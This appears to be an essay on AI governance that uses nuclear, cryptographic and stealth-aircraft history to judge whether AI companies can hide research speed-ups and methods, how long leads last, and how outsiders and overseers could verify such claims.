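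Bletchley Park knew it had broken a cipher when the decrypted messages were readable German, and Lockheed could measure an aircraft's radar echo on a test range. An AI research speed-up is harder to confirm because it is a change in how fast a whole company makes progress, and the company has no version of itself working without AI for comparison.

Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on total output. In a formula economists often use, if code counts for half of the work and the rest does not change, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code counts for a fifth, the multiplier is only about 1.5. Every model Kwa tried gave a multiplier above 2, but he had to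 assume that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

METR ran experiments that timed software developers on tasks with and without AI, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's view that this probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR also stopped trusting the recorded times of developers who ran several AI agents at once.

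A company can therefore understate its speed-up without lying, by publishing a low figure from a wide range of defensible ones. The uncertainty also makes the secret harder for an insider to expose. Mordechai Vanunu's photographs proved that Israel had a plutonium plant but not how many bombs it had made. Someone who leaked an AI company's test scores would likewise have good evidence that the models existed but disputed evidence of the speed-up.

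### How long a lead lasts, and what it is worth

Ord drew a lesson for AI from the atomic bomb. He estimated that key ideas reached the Soviet Union between two months and two years after the British and Americans had them. He argued that even an AI developer with security as tight as that of Los Alamos would have rivals only just behind it, so it could not race ahead and count on having time at the end to make its system safe.

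He also lists when five countries first had each of three weapons. The table converts his dates into years behind the United States.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1 | 9 | 26 | 12 |

Two of the entries overstate the followers' achievements. Most of the 1953 Soviet test's yield came from fission, and Britain bought its missiles from the United States.

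The bomb's history also shows that a country can learn a rival's idea years before it catches up. Moscow had the British report on the bomb's feasibility in 1941 but did not test a bomb until 1949, because Stalin took four years to make it a priority and his industry took four more to build it. An AI company that learned a rival's method could try it in data centers it already had. Ord's lesson about short leads may therefore apply better to AI than to the bomb.

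A short lead may also be worth more in AI, because a model that is good at research could help with almost every step of building its successor. A proximity fuze could not help Merle Tuve's engineers design the next one. Breaking one Enigma key did sometimes help Bletchley break another, because the Germans sent the same text in several ciphers, but that help was narrower.

In a simplified example of this effect, one developer is six months ahead of its rival when it builds a model that doubles the pace of research for anyone who has it. If the leader keeps the model secret, the rival gets the same benefit only when it builds an equally good one. The table shows where both developers stand a year later, in months of work at the old pace, counting from the point the leader had reached when it built the model.

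| | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap in progress | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not speed up research | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 months |
| Leader keeps the model secret | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 months |
| Leader releases the model at once | 24 | 18 | 6 | 3 months |

Secrecy doubles the gap in what the two developers can do, but the rival still reaches each point six months after the leader. That six-month lead would grow only if the leader gained something the rival could not get at the same stage, such as customers or chips. The gap in capability would not widen if improvements became harder to find as fast as AI helped to find them, which would fit Google's report of steady progress.

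### Copying a model whole

Around 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, by Wellerstein's figures, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs could give Moscow the bomb's design but not the plants. Russia reportedly received pieces of an F-117 in 1999, but they did not give it the skill to manufacture the plane.

A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets through training, which is usually the most expensive single step in making the model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Sastry and colleagues, notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid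 Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list how to protect weights and research methods among the open questions.

The old cases therefore make a lead look safer from theft than it is in AI. The thief would get only a single model, though, without the methods for building a better one. A captured list of Enigma settings was similarly limited. It worked immediately and completely, but only until its settings ran out. A stolen model would keep working but fall behind its owner's newest model, and twice as fast if the owner had doubled its pace. In the meantime, it could speed up the thief's own research.

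### Companies with investors and staff who leave

Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, thinks AI differs from the Manhattan Project mainly in its political economy, because private money drives AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that stopped a secret AI project today might have to accept large financial losses, which gives the companies some protection that Groves did not have.

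Private funding also makes secrets harder to keep. Groves and Bush could hide a fivefold rise in costs from nearly all of Congress, but a company that sells shares has to describe its business to investors in filings. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research appeared in such a filing. Outsiders also have to watch for boasting in these filings. The closest parallel among the older cases is the Carter administration's announcement of stealth aircraft technology during an election campaign.

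Companies also have much less control over their employees than Los Alamos did. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how Los Alamos scientists lived in government housing while officials closely monitored their communication with the outside world. AI researchers can change employers. Mansfield found that rivals usually learned how a new industrial product or process worked within about a year.

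Ord also expects secrets to be harder to keep in peacetime or in commercial settings. He considers the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, with help from communist sympathizers that other spy services lacked. Soviet recruiters seldom offered physicists money and had more success appealing to the good of the world. Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could similarly lead people to leak.

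### What outsiders can see

An enemy could not tell from photographs that a cipher had been broken. Training a leading AI model, however, takes many thousands of advanced chips, so Barnett and Scher think countries can probably see much of one another's AI projects for now, though this could change. In one of their scenarios, countries hold back from racing because each can see the others' projects and threaten to sabotage them.

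Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. She also cites a more hopeful study by Baker, who thinks verifying AI treaties could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones. Inspectors would have to focus on the chips and develop their methods in advance.

Large buildings and power lines make it hard to hide that a project exists, but they are poor evidence of how fast its research is going. American photographs of Dimona, for example, did not show how many weapons it supplied. A data center also has an innocent explanation, as Biopreparat did because it made medicines, since the same chips can serve customers or run research. A company that sped up its research by finding better methods might use no more electricity than before.

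An AI company reveals very little by using an internal model for research. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the model's stealth is close to 1, like that of a proximity fuze fired over the ocean, so the company has no reason to wait until the stakes are high to use it. Ultra and Window are therefore poor guides to how an AI company will behave, and a manufacturer that runs a secret process inside its own factory is a better one.

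### Rivals who already believe

Ord describes the knowledge that an atomic bomb could be built as a single bit of information. It was valuable because a government had to commit enormous sums without knowing how much would be enough. He compares the choice to an auction in which losing bidders also have to pay. Hiroshima showed the Soviet government that spending enough would produce a bomb.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most mental work, so each learns little from hearing that another is trying. They are less sure which methods work. Anthropic's redactions fit this, since the company let METR publish the estimate that its pace of progress had doubled but not most of the evidence for how. Hiding a speed-up probably gains a company much less than hiding the methods behind it.

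Governments may react differently from companies, since Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. In a review, Hatz finds no agreement among governments about the risks of AI comparable to the reaction in 1945. Rival companies might therefore learn little from a dramatic public demonstration that AI can speed up its own development, but a government might still start a crash program in response.

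### Secrets that nobody has discovered

A list of famous technical secrets compiled in 1970 would have included Magic and the atomic bomb, which the public learned about in 1945 after about five years or less. It would have left out Ultra and Colossus, which stayed secret for more than thirty years, and public-key cryptography, which James Ellis had proved possible that January and GCHQ kept secret until 1997. Also in 1970, the Defense Science Board guessed that well-guarded information stays secret for about five years.

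A list of concealed breakthroughs compiled in 2026 leaves out secrets that are still being kept, and this gap is worst for recent ones. A secret that began in 2010 can appear on the list only if it lasted less than sixteen years. An AI company may therefore be able to hide its methods for longer than the famous leaks suggest.

Wellerstein thinks that Germany and Japan remained ignorant of the Manhattan Project largely because they had hardly any effective spies in the United States, and that they missed several prominent leaks. If so, the project's success at keeping its secret makes its precautions look more effective than they were. The same precautions would probably work less well for an AI company whose rivals watch it closely.

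Nobody knows the size of either error, so they cannot be assumed to cancel out. Hatz adds that the atomic bomb was invented only once, so historians have only one case to learn from, and that its records may also be biased.

### Why use the cases at all

Tooze's deepest objection applies to any historical comparison. He thinks people choose analogies with endings they can bear, and so talk more readily about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. He thinks they then underestimate how new their own situation is.

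The best reply is Hatz's finding that nuclear history is useful even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, which help people say exactly how two situations differ, and it provides examples of failed policies to avoid. It also makes bold ideas respectable, because Niels Bohr once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt. A failed comparison can also be useful, since working out why nuclear inspections would not suit software shows what an AI inspector would need to examine instead.

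Her method favored this conclusion, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and writers who thought the comparison worthless would seldom have made any. She also suspects that AI is changing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history may be a different one by the time researchers finish studying it. But officials already use the analogy, so it is better to draw it carefully.

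The bomb may be especially useful for understanding people's motives. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched a history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity, and thought those reasons sounded much like the ones AI developers give today. Ord calls the bomb's history "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and says nobody should use it as a map.

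### Findings that survive the differences

The findings about oversight apply best to AI. Groves kept the bomb secret from Truman when Truman was a senator but not from Stalin, and the Pentagon hid stealth from most of Congress after the Soviets could have read about it in *Aviation Week*. This happened because rivals employ experts who know what to look for and legislators usually do not, and nothing about chips or model weights changes that. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviewed, argue that secrecy damages discussion inside the organizations that practice it too, and weakens the trust that cooperation needs.

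Outsiders will probably also keep misjudging hidden work. Georgy Flerov guessed correctly from the silence in the journals that the Americans were working on a bomb, but he could not tell from it how far they had got. Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons program. Such mistakes are more likely in AI because speed-ups are hard to measure, so even a company that wanted to reassure its rivals would struggle to prove how fast it was going.

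The lesson of Curveball is that someone independent should check a claim before anyone acts on it. This also applies to AI, but the check has to be different. UN inspectors disproved part of Curveball's story by visiting one building. Nobody can check a research speed-up that way, so an evaluator needs access to a company's internal records and staff, as METR had at Anthropic.

The time spans in the historical cases are the least reliable guide to AI. The Soviet Union and the manufacturers who imitated their competitors still had to build something after they learned the secret, but a rival that stole a model's weights and already had the chips would not have to.
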